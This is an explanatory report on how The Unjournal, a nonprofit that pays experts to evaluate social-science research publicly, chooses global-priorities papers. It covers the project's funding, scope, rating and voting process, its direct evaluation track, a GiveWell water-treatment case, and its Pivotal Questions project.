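# How The Unjournal chooses global-priorities research to evaluate

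## What The Unjournal is and what it counts as global-priorities research

The Unjournal is a nonprofit that pays experts to evaluate research in public, outside academic journals. Most of the research comes from economics and other quantitative social sciences. The Unjournal looks for what it calls global-priorities research, meaning work that can improve decisions with large effects on the welfare of people and animals or on humanity's future. It publishes no papers itself. According to The Unjournal's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, it evaluates work that authors have already posted on open archives and doesn't charge them, and they can still submit the same paper to almost any journal.

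One reason to evaluate research outside journals is speed. According to The Unjournal's *Global priorities*, an economics paper routinely takes two to six years to go from first presentation to publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The journal then keeps the referees' reports secret. A funder who wants to use the paper before it is published has to judge it alone.

David Reinstein, an economist who had spent about 15 years in British universities, founded The Unjournal while working at Rethink Priorities, a research organization with ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. He applied for a grant from the blog Astral Codex Ten, which passed the application to the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker. The fund approved it, and work began around 21 February 2022. The Unjournal's *ACX/LTFF grant proposal (as submitted, successful)*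 set out a plan to evaluate 25 papers of "EA-relevant/adjacent research" in the first year, with two reviews of each at $250 a review. Reinstein cut the target to 15 papers that July. The Unjournal's *Updates (earlier)* lists ten papers, 21 evaluations and five replies from authors by the end of the pilot in August 2023. By then the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a larger donor with similar concerns, had awarded the project $565,000. This allowed it to hire staff and pay evaluators more, according to The Unjournal's *Previous updates*.

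Sources differ on when the project became a nonprofit. Reinstein and his colleague Davit Jintcharadze give 2023 as the founding year. The first federal tax return, which the data site Siviq reproduces, lists 2024 as the year of formation, and Granted AI's *Unjournal Inc* also dates the tax-exempt ruling to 2024. The project probably began full operations in 2023 and formed its legal entity in 2024.

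### What an evaluation costs

The Unjournal publishes an evaluation package for each paper it evaluates. The package usually contains two expert reports with ratings, a summary by the manager who recruited the experts, and any reply from the authors. Evaluators rate the paper on seven criteria, giving each a percentile and an interval that shows how unsure they are (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026, *Just Ask the Model*). Packages vary in size. EconPapers' listing of *The Unjournal Evaluations* shows three evaluations of a review of the discount rate used by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs donations based on estimated cost-effectiveness. One of the three is brief, and only one evaluator signed.

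The latest count is 57 packages, from an Unjournal draft written no later than May 2026 and annotated by Reinstein on Hypothes.is. Most are recent. The Unjournal counted 45 papers with full evaluations in 2024 and 2025.

Fifty-seven is a small number compared with the working papers that social scientists post every year, because money is limited. Academic journals mostly rely on unpaid referees. The Unjournal pays its evaluators because it wants careful reports on time and has no journal favours to offer in return. Reinstein and Jintcharadze (2025), in *The Unjournal*, estimate that one more package costs about $1,700: $900 for two evaluators, $400 for the manager, $250 for editing and hosting, and $150 for the people who find and rate candidate papers. The organization spent $174,709 in 2024, of which $26,415 went to evaluators and evaluation managers, according to Siviq. At the 2025 rates,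 that $26,415 would cover about twenty packages, so someone has to choose which papers to evaluate.

### A definition built on decisions

The Unjournal's *What is global-priorities-relevant research?*, part of its public handbook, offers a candidate definition. Under this definition, research has direct global impact through the value of the information it gives to people, governments and funders who have decisions to make. Value of information, a term from decision theory, is how much better a decision is expected to turn out because the decision-maker learned something first. The research need not settle the question, but it should leave readers better informed in a Bayesian sense, with their probabilities more concentrated on fewer answers. Better decisions are valued for their effects on the welfare of humans and other sentient beings, and on the survival and flourishing of life, civilization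 and human values. According to a footnote, nobody has yet specified how to measure the effects on welfare.

Suppose a funder has $10 million and two options. Option A yields 100 units of benefit for certain. Option B is equally likely to yield 160 units or 20, an average of 90. Without further research, the funder picks A and gets 100. If a study can settle which value B has, there is a half chance that it will show 160 and the funder will switch to B, and a half chance that it will show 20 and the funder will stay with A. The average of 160 and 100 is 130, so the study has an expected value of 30 units. If B could yield at most 80, the same study, done just as well, would be worth nothing to this decision, because the funder would choose A whatever it found.

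The Unjournal commissions evaluations of studies, though, and an evaluation has its own value, usually smaller than the study's. Suppose the study of B already exists, but the funder thinks it equally likely to be sound or to be so flawed that its answer is no better than a coin toss. If it reports 160, the chance that B really yields 160 is three in four, so B's average becomes 125 and the funder chooses B. If it reports 20, the funder stays with A. Overall, the funder expects 112.5. An evaluation that reveals whether the study is sound raises this to 115, because the funder expects 130 when the study is sound and falls back on A's 100 when it is not. The evaluation is therefore worth 2.5 units, or $250,000 at A's rate. That is far more than its $1,700 cost, but only because the funder has $10 million at stake and would act on the answer. The Unjournal's *What specific areas do we cover?*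 likewise asks both whether the research could have an impact and whether an evaluation of it could.

The example also shows a weakness in the definition. Tighter beliefs are worth nothing to a funder unless some possible result would change its choice. In the version where B tops out at 80, the study removes all doubt about B and still adds nothing. A paper could also help a funder by making it less certain, if it showed that a confident estimate had rested on a bad method. Research is therefore valuable because it can improve the decision, and more concentrated beliefs are at best a sign that it has done so.

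GiveWell's support for water treatment comes close to a real case. A 2022 meta-analysis of water treatment trials by Michael Kremer and colleagues strongly influenced GiveWell, which has put over $145 million into water quality grants. As of late 2025, no peer-reviewed journal had published the meta-analysis. The Unjournal's evaluators found it useful but raised substantial problems with how it pooled the trials and estimated costs, and the authors revised it. In The Unjournal's account, Reinstein and Jintcharadze write that GiveWell then said in conversation that the exchange had strengthened its confidence in chlorination. They don't report that GiveWell redirected any grants. The evaluation may still have been worth commissioning, because it could have found a fatal flaw.

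Reinstein's team has declined to make the definition official. The Unjournal explains that it is close to how some of the team think about impact, and that they want to stay open to other approaches. The team relies on ratings and votes rather than doing calculations like the ones above for each paper.

The definition deliberately excludes basic research, meaning work used mainly as a building block for other research, even though such work may be very valuable. It also excludes learning the truth for its own sake, which the team has tended not to prioritize. In practice, The Unjournal does not apply the first exclusion strictly. It commissioned an evaluation of *Replicability & Generalisability: A Guide to CEA discounts*, where CEA stands for cost-effectiveness analysis, an estimate of how much good a sum of money does. The guide covers how far analysts should mark down a trial's result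 when they apply it elsewhere, because the result may not replicate and the new setting may differ. It doesn't compare charities, but a funder who changes the discount changes every estimate that uses it, so the guide is closely linked to funding decisions. The Unjournal has not settled how indirect that link can be, and its *What research to target?* lists the place of theoretical and methodological work as a question for discussion.

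### Scope by method and by cause

A paper can matter a great deal to a decision and still fall outside The Unjournal's scope. The Unjournal applies four tests:

- The main question has to concern human behaviour or beliefs and their consequences.
- The work has to be quantitative and use scientific methods.
- It should address one specific question, or a small cluster, so broad overviews of other people's research do not qualify.
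- Anyone must be able to read it without a paywall.

The Unjournal's scope clearly includes economics, psychology, political science and applied statistics, as well as policy evaluation and business fields such as finance. It includes medical research that targets human behaviour, but excludes physics, biology, computer science and engineering "at least for now".

The Unjournal limits its scope for practical reasons. Its founder and team know how to judge social science, and other fields already have their own initiatives, such as Peer Community In for biology. The limits don't follow from the value of information, since a paper on vaccine chemistry could inform a bigger decision than most papers in economics. They are also flexible. To evaluate a 2022 forecast of cultured-meat production by Rethink Priorities, The Unjournal hired an economist who works on forecasting and a biologist who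 works on growing meat from cells.

The Unjournal doesn't rule out any cause, but it sorts topics in a list by how fully it has taken them on. The list is undated and marked as a work in progress. The text below describes the list as it stood in April 2026.

The Unjournal mainly evaluates research on development economics and on health in low- and middle-income countries. Two papers from the pilot are typical. One is on whether celebrity endorsements on Twitter promoted vaccination in Indonesia, and the other is on a randomized programme on the governance of non-profit healthcare providers in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Other established areas were the environment, covering conservation and pollution's harm to health, and the economics of innovation and of happiness.

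Animal welfare was a less established area. The Unjournal was prioritizing more work on markets for animal products and attitudes to animals, as well as on psychology and research methods. In policy and governance, it already covered the economics of welfare and governance but was only considering voting, lobbying, institutional decision-making, authoritarian government and war.

The Unjournal divided AI and the long-term future in the same way. It counted the social impact of AI and the prediction of catastrophic risks as established areas, and listed AI governance and safety, long-term growth, forecasting and the long-term future of civilization as under consideration. It had no standing commitment to this second group, but had already published evaluations of a survey of expert opinion on good practice in AI safety and governance, and of a long-run tournament in which participants forecast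 existential risks.

In its *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026), which opened a team discussion that April, The Unjournal acknowledged that it had treated AI as a priority for more than a year without developing a clear strategy. According to its *Response Synthesis* (2026), six of the nine people who replied pointed to the economics of AI, above all its effects on work, and most were reluctant to move into technical AI safety, where other venues and specialist groups already operate. Reinstein worried that the popular answer might "stay comfortably mid-impact". Labour economics suits the evaluators The Unjournal can find, but the highest-stakes decisions may concern how governments and companies control dangerous systems, and research on those questions often contains little that an economist can test.

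By autumn 2026 the balance had begun to shift. Drafts that Reinstein annotated on Hypothes.is mention a 12-month stream of evaluations whose topics include self-improving AI and the growth it might drive. The drafts also include material to prepare evaluators for an economics paper by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, which models how different paths of AI progress would affect output, wages and unemployment.

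### Whose priorities?

Reinstein has also tested the idea of relevance on an agenda from the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a research centre at the University of Oxford. The agenda, published in 2020, leaned heavily on formal theory in philosophy, economics and decision science. Its first half concerned longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now, and its second half covered general problems of setting priorities. Reinstein went through the headings and recorded what he called a first-pass impression of each.

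He judged nine of the sixteen headings more relevant to The Unjournal and marked three of those as the clearest fits: reducing catastrophic risk; economic growth, population and inequality; and how cost-effectiveness varies across interventions. The more relevant group also included forecasting the long-term future, institutions, the timing of spending, hedging between options, and the modelling and coordination of altruism. He put five of the eight longtermist headings in the less relevant group, including the value of humanity's future, moral uncertainty and the case for longtermism itself, but only two of the general ones, decision theory and epistemology.

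Some of these demotions look odd under the candidate definition. If an argument about the value of the future persuaded a large funder to move its money from malaria nets to preventing pandemics, few pieces of research would have changed a bigger decision. The sorting makes more sense as a judgment about what suits The Unjournal's evaluators. They have most to offer when there is an estimate or a model to check, and philosophers argue about the value of the future mostly without data.

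A more basic complaint is about where the lists come from. Apart from GPI, The Unjournal directs readers to agendas from Open Philanthropy, the Happier Lives Institute, Animal Charity Evaluators, Rethink Priorities and 80,000 Hours, nearly all of which have ties to effective altruism. Its funders have similar ties. The Unjournal names the Survival and Flourishing Fund as its largest grantor, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. This matters because the value of information depends on who is using it, for what decision and with what aims. A study of pension reform might be very useful to a finance ministry and useless to a funder choosing between malaria nets and cage-free campaigns. If the team relies on one movement to learn which decisions matter, it will tend to overlook research that would help everybody else.

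In a handbook footnote, The Unjournal acknowledges that most of the links are EA-associated and says it aims to include a wider range over time. In its guidance on choosing research, it promises to consult "not only EA-linked sources". It also proposes taking a set of influential global-priorities publications, looking up what they cite, and sorting the citations by field and journal. This check would depend less on anyone's agenda, although someone would still have to choose the starting set.

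The EA sources still have an advantage. These funders publish their reasoning and say which findings would change their minds, which makes it easier to tell whether a study could change a decision. Outside material has proved harder to use. Reinstein found UNICEF's strategic plan difficult to connect to research, and saw little follow-through on the grand challenges that the US National Science Foundation had asked economists to describe in 2010. The tilt toward EA sources has also had a limited effect on what The Unjournal has evaluated, since development economics and global health are mainstream academic fields with many users outside the movement. It probably matters more in deciding which newer areas get attention next. Progress on the promised widening of sources is hard to see, since The Unjournal lists no syllabi under its heading for those from outside effective altruism and asks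 readers for suggestions.

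## From asking authors to ratings and votes, 2022 to 2025

The Unjournal began by asking the public to suggest research and paying for the suggestions it used. In April 2022 Reinstein posted a call on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, titled *What pivotal and useful research would you like to see*. He wanted specific papers that large donors relied on and that outside experts should check, mostly empirical social science at or near academic standards of rigour. Reinstein (2022), in *Bounties for suggestions, setting the rules*, offered $250 for each of up to three suggestions adopted for the pilot, and between $150 and $300 to one other entrant chosen at random. He guessed that 30 people would qualify.

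Far fewer did. After six days he had about ten responses, many of which named general areas rather than papers. When he awarded the prizes in July, four people had made eligible suggestions. One winner was Ross Tieman of ALLFED, a group that works on feeding people after a global catastrophe. Tieman also co-wrote the first paper that The Unjournal evaluated. Reinstein's own examples in the post had included ALLFED's work, so the bounty may not have brought in anything he would have missed. The team also searched reading lists, research agendas and the papers that EA researchers cited most. Then, according to The Unjournal's *Pilot*, it turned to the working papers of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organization that economists can join only by invitation.

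### Evaluating papers without permission

Through October 2022, the team evaluated a paper only if its authors agreed, according to The Unjournal's *Project submission, selection and prioritization*. The Unjournal then opened a direct evaluation track, in which it tells authors that an evaluation is coming but does not ask their permission. The track first covered NBER papers and later expanded to other work.

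The Unjournal's *"Direct evaluation" track* gives several reasons for the change. NBER papers influence policy long before any journal has reviewed them, and many never reach a journal. Readers rarely learn about their weaknesses unless they attend a seminar. The team also thought authors would find public criticism less frightening if many of their peers were receiving it. And some academics worry that submitting to The Unjournal would look like a rejection of the normal system, but nobody can accuse them of that if The Unjournal picked the paper.

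Nearly all NBER papers are eligible, and papers already published in peer-reviewed journals generally are too. For other working papers, the rules depend on how secure the authors' careers are. The Unjournal evaluates a paper without permission if the lead authors have long-term posts at respected institutions or are clearly not pursuing academic careers. Authors with a tenure-track post at a top university and a paper in a leading journal also count as secure. If one of the authors is a PhD student close to graduating, or an untenured academic outside the top programmes, the team normally asks first. But if the research already influences a lot of funding or policy, the team will evaluate it whether or not the authors agree.

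Authors on the direct track can point the team to a newer version of their paper or ask for particular kinds of feedback. In *For research authors*, The Unjournal promises them two weeks to reply before the evaluations appear, and the reply goes into the same package. They can also ask the team to embargo the evaluations, for example until the academic job market closes. According to The Unjournal's *'Conditional embargos' & exceptions*, embargoes are mainly for early-career researchers and normally last no more than 14 months.

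Another sample embargo depends on the ratings. If any evaluator rates the paper below 3.25 on a five-point scale of the journal tier it deserves, the evaluations are published after six months. If every evaluator rates it 4.5 or higher, the delay is three weeks. The Unjournal says it might or might not agree to such terms. They would protect a junior author, but readers would see good evaluations sooner than bad ones.

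Most of what is known about authors' views of this process comes from The Unjournal itself. Its *Authors on Unjournal evaluations* (2026) reports survey responses from eight of the more than 57 authors whose work it had evaluated. Most of the eight had not submitted their papers for evaluation. Respondents' ratings of the evaluations' quality ranged from 30 to 90 out of 100, with an average of about 59. Several complained that the reports arrived too late to act on, at or after the paper's acceptance by a journal. One found an evaluator poorly matched to the subfield.

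The most serious objection was about incentives. One author wrote that a journal's referees demand a lot of work, but the work leads to a publication and the journal usually keeps the criticism private. The Unjournal publishes the criticism and does not offer journal publication. That author would be unlikely to take part again. Another was "nervous about potentially getting a bad review and then having it online". No author appears to have independently published such a complaint.

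The Unjournal accepts that the incentives are a problem, but disputes that public evaluation harms authors on average. It argues that readers who know the evaluations are unbiased can't expect them to lower their opinion of a paper, because if they did, they should have lowered it already. This is correct about the average, but an author may care about more than that. Suppose a hiring committee rates a candidate's paper 70 out of 100 and hires anyone above 65. A public evaluation will move its rating to 80 or 60, with equal chances. The average is still 70, but a candidate who was certain of the job now has an even chance of losing it. The Unjournal concedes that its argument may be weaker for junior researchers, and the embargo is meant for them.

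The Unjournal also tells authors that submitting a paper shows confidence. Authors on the direct track can't show confidence this way because they didn't submit their papers. The team expected these authors to engage less. Klotzbücher and colleagues found formal replies to 16 of 57 evaluations and clear revisions in at least five papers, but they don't separate authors who had agreed from those who had not.

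### Ratings and a vote

Besides asking for consent, the team needed a way to rank the papers it might evaluate. The Unjournal's *Process* (2023), dated 15 December, briefly outlines the procedure. Field specialists, the team members who find, rate and discuss candidate papers in one area, rated each suggestion. Their area team gave feedback, and management made the final decision.

The Unjournal (2026) published a fuller version with its prototype scoring tool in March 2026:

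1. Someone suggests a paper, discusses its relevance and gives it a prioritization rating from 0 to 100.
2. A second team member rates the paper without seeing the first rating.
3. If the two ratings average at least 65, the field group votes, on a scale from "Strong Yes" to "Strong No".
4. An evaluation manager commissions two or more public evaluations.

The 2023 outline does not mention the hidden rating, the threshold of 65 or the vote, so the team may have introduced them at any point between then and the 2026 version. The 2026 version does not specify whether management still makes the final decision.

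The second person rates a paper without seeing the first rating, which helps enforce an older rule that more than one team member must support a paper. If they could see a rating of 90, they would probably rate the paper closer to 90 themselves. But averaging the ratings can favour a paper that only one person likes. A paper with ratings of 92 and 40 averages 66 and goes to a vote, while a paper that both people rate 64 does not. The vote can still reject a paper that only one person likes, but neither description covers how often this happens.

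Suggestions can still come from outside the team. In *Seeking important GH or IDEV working papers to evaluate*, Briggs invited authors to send in their own work on global health and development, and asked grant-making staff at organizations like GiveWell for papers they were about to use.

### Relevance, prominence and influence

The Unjournal's *Prioritization ratings* offers one way to think about what a rating of 80 should mean, using three attributes. Decision relevance is how much the research bears on a real, high-stakes choice. Prominence is how much attention it already gets, especially from academics. Influence is how much it already affects decisions outside academia. All three are matters of degree, and none of them measures quality.

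The Unjournal will probably want to evaluate a paper that is relevant and prominent, however strong or weak its methods look. The case is stronger if the paper is recent, raises difficult questions of method and has not appeared in a highly respected journal. The team tends not to treat work as prominent if famous researchers put it together quickly for a conference or a consulting job.

The Unjournal usually doesn't choose prominent papers that are less relevant. It may choose one that indirectly helps more relevant research, for instance by introducing a new method or drawing attention to a neglected field such as animal welfare. An innovative format, such as a document that lets readers rerun the analysis, also counts in such a paper's favour.

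Some research is influential but has little academic standing. For example, a major charity might base its grants on a report by people without strong academic credentials. The Unjournal will probably want to evaluate such work too, often through its applied and policy stream, which it expected to make up roughly 10 or 15% of its work. The Unjournal's *"Applied and Policy" Track* explains that much of the most useful research never goes to a journal, even though it uses technical methods from academia. The evaluators are still mostly academics or people with similar training, but they do not have to say which tier of journal the work deserves. The team labels these evaluations separately to protect the reputation of the academic ones.

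Signs of rigour matter much only for relevant research that is neither prominent nor influential. Suppose two studies each have a one-in-three chance of being sound. Funders already rely on one of them, and nobody has heard of the other. A critical evaluation of the well-known study could stop funders from wasting money, and a favourable one could give them reason to spend more. A critical evaluation of the unknown study would change nothing, because nobody was going to use it, so evaluating it is useful only if it turns out to be sound. If a quick look at its methods raised the chance of that to two in three, the expected benefit of evaluating it would double.

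For the same reason, The Unjournal may put a prominent but flawed paper ahead of a rigorous one that nobody reads. Flaws alone aren't enough reason to choose a paper, because an evaluation would add little if every funder already knew about them.

### What another evaluation would add

The Unjournal also adapts a test that effective altruists use to compare causes, based on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is the good that the research could do directly. For neglectedness, The Unjournal asks where journals are failing useful research in ways that it could fix, rather than whether few people are working on a problem, which is the usual meaning. Tractability depends on whether an evaluation would yield much insight and whether the team has expertise in the field. It also helps if the research makes near-term predictions, because the team can then check how well the paper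 and its evaluation held up. The Unjournal has no formula for combining the three criteria, and it advises staff not to apply them too rigidly.

A paper is less neglected, and so a lower priority, once someone has credibly evaluated it in public. Readers usually learn more from the first careful evaluation than from the next one. A replication or publication in a journal with very high standards can partly substitute for such an evaluation. An ordinary journal article may still qualify, since some fields review papers quickly or without consulting outside experts. Anyone who suggests a published paper has to say why it needs more review.

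A paper can also stop being neglected while The Unjournal is working on it, which the authors in the survey complained about. The Unjournal evaluated *Selecting the Most Effective Nudge*, a large experiment on encouraging immunization. According to The Unjournal, the paper's authors declined to reply formally, noting that *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, had accepted it.

### The papers it chose

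Judging by their titles, eight of the ten packages from 2023 in The Unjournal's public series were about health or the environment. The other two were a paper on AI and economic growth and the study that was the subject of the first evaluation. Environmental and health research again dominated the 45 papers evaluated in 2024 and 2025, according to The Unjournal's review of them, which also describes a good deal of work on development, democratic governance and philosophy. The text of that review does not include a current count by cause.

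The first evaluation, published in February 2023, was not typical. It covered *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, in which Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of protecting humanity's future. One was to develop foods that need no sunlight, such as mushrooms, in case a nuclear war darkened the sky. The other was to work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. In one version of their model, they were about 99% confident that the next dollar would do more good if spent on food, and 86% confident that this would still be true after $100 million had been spent.

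In the 2022 call, Reinstein had given two reasons for looking at ALLFED's work. It was one of the most concrete projects aimed at preventing extinction, and it relied on simulations by engineers that an economist or policy analyst ought to check. But the paper had already appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and the team had planned to leave published work out of the pilot. In a forum discussion, *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*, Reinstein called the paper an exception, a somewhat niche piece that mainly interested effective altruists. Most other papers in the queue were NBER papers or similar.

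The three evaluators gave the paper 90, 85 and 80 for relevance to global priorities, but 40, 80 and 65 overall. The relevance ratings seem to support the team's judgment that the paper mattered, although the evaluators had read the team's reasons for choosing it before rating it. One of them, the cost-effectiveness analyst Alex Bates, thought it premature to move money out of AI safety based on this paper alone. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that they had wanted to attract more money to resilient foods, not to take it from AI safety, and agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low.

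*Forecasting Existential Risks* went through the applied stream in July 2024 (The Unjournal, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 2024). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament held from June to October 2022, whose participants were either experts on particular dangers or people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The public listing gives no reason for the choice, but the report fits the stream's criteria well because it deals with high-stakes questions, wasn't a conventional journal article and used methods that specialists can assess.

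The listing also gives no information about a meta-analysis that Seth Ariel Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur titled *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*. The paper fits The Unjournal's wish for more work on attitudes to animal products. After the evaluations, in *Can we do useful meta-analysis*, Reinstein described the research as ambitious and useful but limited in important ways, and encouraged others to build on its shared database.

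Klotzbücher and colleagues ranked 45 evaluated papers by the average overall rating that human evaluators gave them. The resilient-foods paper and the meat meta-analysis were both in the bottom seven. The team does choose papers that experts later criticize, as its principles imply. Its quick checks for rigour may also not work very well on less prestigious research. Testing this fairly would require ratings for the papers the team turned down, which nobody has evaluated.

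### Prestige and self-interest

Critics could object that these criteria reward prestige. Famous economists already get plenty of seminars, referees and readers, while an unknown researcher with a useful paper may get none. In the 2023 forum discussion, a commenter asked whether The Unjournal should try to make effective altruists' own research more rigorous instead of seeking acceptance from universities. Reinstein agreed that this would be valuable and perhaps easier. But he wanted to start with conventional academic work because he needed influential academics to take the project seriously, and he thought it would be harder to win them over if The Unjournal began with informal reports.

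The Unjournal also replies that prominence matters because more people act on a prominent paper, so an error in it does more harm. That is a good argument for evaluating influential research, but a paper's academic prominence often doesn't match its practical influence, as The Unjournal's own list of attributes recognizes. The permission rules further favor prominent researchers. The team can evaluate a professor's working paper without asking, but an obscure junior author's paper has to look rigorous and the author has to agree, so a rule designed to protect junior researchers also makes their work harder to evaluate.

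The applied stream corrects for some of this. The Unjournal has also announced a plan to evaluate at least one piece of research from each organization in its field that has received more than about $300,000 from EA-aligned or similar funders. It listed 15 organizations whose work it had not yet covered, and in 2025 it published evaluations of research from two of them, Rethink Priorities and the Happier Lives Institute. One stated aim is to learn how far to trust research that effective altruists produce. However, The Unjournal plans to let each organization nominate a paper, and most would presumably pick one of their best.

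A different worry is that The Unjournal chooses papers for its own benefit, which it admits plays some part. In its guidance on choosing research, it lists funding, credibility, visibility and academic status as things to consider besides direct impact, and asks what will "drive further interest and funding". The justification is that an organization with more money and a better reputation can do more good later.

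The team says the applied stream may have a direct impact and please the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but could distract the team from changing academia and lower its status there. Topics that academics see as niche, such as the economics of AI safety, might do the same. Behavioural and experimental economics would probably attract more academics but have less direct impact. The team also worries that outsiders may suspect favouritism if managers can push their favourite papers through quickly, though strict rules would be slower and less interesting for the managers.

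Little evidence suggests that the main funder's interests have decided the overall mix of papers. The fund's main concern is humanity's long-term survival, but the papers are mostly about health and the environment. Academic status is more likely to have influenced the choices, because The Unjournal focused on NBER papers early on partly to gain it. Those papers may have been the most useful to evaluate anyway, but there seems to be no outside review of the choices.

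Outsiders can check some of this. The Unjournal shares a live database of research in its pipeline, which it later expanded to include papers it had ranked lower or set aside, for example because they fell slightly outside its scope. Anyone can use the database to recommend a paper. Some rows and columns remain private. The detailed guidelines for prioritization ratings are also private, so readers can't yet check whether the team followed them. The team says it will release the guidelines once they have settled and it has removed sensitive examples.

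## Starting from funders' questions, 2024 to 2026

In the process described so far, a team member finds a paper and then considers who might use it. Funders can also be involved earlier. Some recommend papers or publish research agendas, and some base grants on studies that no journal has reviewed, which gives The Unjournal a reason to evaluate those studies. In 2024, The Unjournal began asking funders directly which open questions mattered most to their decisions.

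The organizations that have most clearly taken part are Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs who have promised part of their wealth to charity, and Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors. The Unjournal contacted about 18 organizations by email, by online chat and at conferences, according to its project log, *PQ*. By June 2025 Matt Lerner of Founders Pledge had discussed several possible questions with the team, and Animal Charity Evaluators had met with the team repeatedly and suggested a question that it adopted. The Unjournal keeps the log itself, but the log includes names and dates that either organization could dispute.

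There is less evidence for two larger funders, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Unjournal named both in 2024 among the organizations it would ask for questions, but neither suggested any of the four questions it chose. The log records talks with Matt Clancy, who worked on innovation policy at Open Philanthropy. They led to some research on one question but no full project. The Unjournal's *Pivotal questions* lists GiveWell and Coefficient Giving among the funders who need an answer to the question behind a March 2026 workshop. It also states that funders attended, but not which ones. GiveWell's best-documented connection with The Unjournal is through a paper GiveWell was already using.

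### Water treatment and GiveWell

Before 2022, GiveWell had given little to water treatment. Trials showed that chlorine cut diarrhoea by 23%, and gut infections caused about 14.5% of deaths among young children in the poorest countries. Multiplying these figures gives a fall of only 3.3% in child deaths, according to GiveWell's *Footnotes for "A major update in our assessment of water quality interventions"*.

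In *Water Treatment And Child Mortality*, Kremer, Luby and colleagues (2023) looked at deaths directly. Most trials were too small to detect an effect on mortality, so they identified 52 randomized trials and pooled the 18 for which they could obtain data on child deaths. They estimate that treating water lowers the odds of a child dying before age five by 24 to 27%. In one of their two statistical models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 37%. They put the cost at $28 to $72 per disability-adjusted life year (DALY) averted, which is roughly a year of healthy life saved.

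In April 2022, before the working paper came out, Kaplan (2022) announced in *A major update in our assessment of water quality interventions* that new evidence had changed GiveWell's view and that water treatment could absorb hundreds of millions of dollars. The meta-analysis had influenced over $145 million in grants without any journal review, which made it an obvious candidate for evaluation. The people involved also had close ties. Kremer and colleagues list GiveWell among the paper's funders. GiveWell disclosed that Kremer had co-founded a programme that later joined Evidence Action, a charity that runs chlorination programmes, and that another author, Stephen Luby, was on its board of advisers.

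GiveWell questioned the headline figure. In *Water Quality Interventions*, its staff pooled only the five chlorination trials they trusted most and estimated a 14% fall in child deaths, though they did not consider the evidence strong. Alex Cohen, a GiveWell researcher, explained that even this estimate implied that chlorine prevented about three deaths from other causes for every diarrhoea death it prevented. GiveWell therefore paid for follow-up research by Kremer's team.

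The Unjournal published its evaluations in September 2024. Sharma Waddington and Masset (2024), in *Evaluation 1 of "Water Treatment and Child Mortality"*, had written their own review of many of the same trials. They praised the effort to collect unpublished data on deaths, but gave the paper 50 out of 100. Their criticisms included:

- The authors had left out apparently eligible trials, including two small ones in which more people died in the groups that treated their water.
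- They had included a trial in households affected by HIV, although their registered plan excluded such groups.
- Half of the 18 trials' odds ratios had changed by 0.04 or more since the previous draft, without explanation.
- Trials that followed children for more than a year showed no significant effect on deaths.
- Researchers in many trials visited families often, which may have made them treat their water more carefully than they would in an ordinary programme.
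- The paper did not mention the authors' ties to Evidence Action.

They also objected that the authors had estimated chlorine's cost-effectiveness using an average that included filters and other methods. GiveWell had already avoided this by pooling only chlorination trials. The unexplained changes to the odds ratios mattered more to GiveWell because it used the same data on deaths, so an error there could have carried over into its own estimate.

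Więcek, Maertens and colleagues (2024) replied that September in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations of "Water treatment and child mortality"*. According to The Unjournal, they answered in detail and adopted many of the suggestions in a new version. The main estimate hardly changed, from an odds ratio of 0.75 in the draft the evaluators read, which had 18 trials, to 0.76 now. The estimated effect had already shrunk before the evaluation. A co-author, Witold Więcek (2023), in *Water Treatment and Child Mortality*, gave a 30% reduction from 15 trials for the first version. Any improvement was probably in how the authors handled and reported the evidence.

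The claim that GiveWell became more confident in chlorination after the evaluation rests on The Unjournal's report of private conversations. GiveWell has published a lot about its reasoning on water, but no public statement by GiveWell about the evaluation has turned up.

### Choosing the question first

GiveWell's reliance on the water paper was public, so The Unjournal could see why it mattered. For most papers the team has to guess. Its Pivotal Questions project reverses the order, by finding a question that could change an organization's decisions and then choosing papers that help answer it. The plan has six steps:

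1. An organization names a question that could affect its funding or policy over the next few years.
2. The Unjournal works with it to make the question precise, and publishes the wording for comment.
3. The organization and outside experts record what they currently believe.
4. The Unjournal picks roughly two to five relevant papers and pays experts to evaluate them with the question in mind. The experts can discuss the papers with each other.
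5. The papers' authors and the organization respond, and participants update their beliefs.
6. An evaluation manager writes a synthesis with an overall estimate, which can also settle bets on forecasting sites.

The discussion in the fourth step differs from ordinary refereeing. The Unjournal cites evidence that the average of experts' estimates becomes somewhat more accurate after the experts talk with each other.

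The Unjournal's *Why "operationalizable questions"?* gives three reasons for requiring questions with a definite, preferably numerical, answer. First, The Unjournal mostly evaluates research that answers such questions. Second, a precise question is more likely to have a useful answer. The page refers to the "42" trap, after the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that spends millions of years finding an answer to a question nobody has worked out. Third, a precise question lets people check forecasts and see whether beliefs changed.

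Reinstein tested this requirement on a question from the careers charity 80,000 Hours about whether AI could lead to "very bad outcomes". He gave it 3 out of 10 for precision, because almost anything "could" happen. His alternative was to ask for the chance that at least 10% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, and how that chance depends on spending on computing power. Two people can express their disagreement about this version in numbers, but it no longer covers suffering that causes no deaths, which 80,000 Hours had specifically mentioned.

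The team sketched 19 possible questions and expected to take on at least one for each organization. It then found that the most important ones took a lot of work to define, and cut the pilot to four. The Unjournal lists them with their origins:

- How far do plant-based products replace animal products? (Animal Charity Evaluators)
- How reliable is the WELLBY, a unit equal to a one-point rise in life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, for one year? (Founders Pledge)
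- How should a funder convert between WELLBYs and DALYs? (Founders Pledge)
- How much will cultured meat cost? (The Unjournal's own team)

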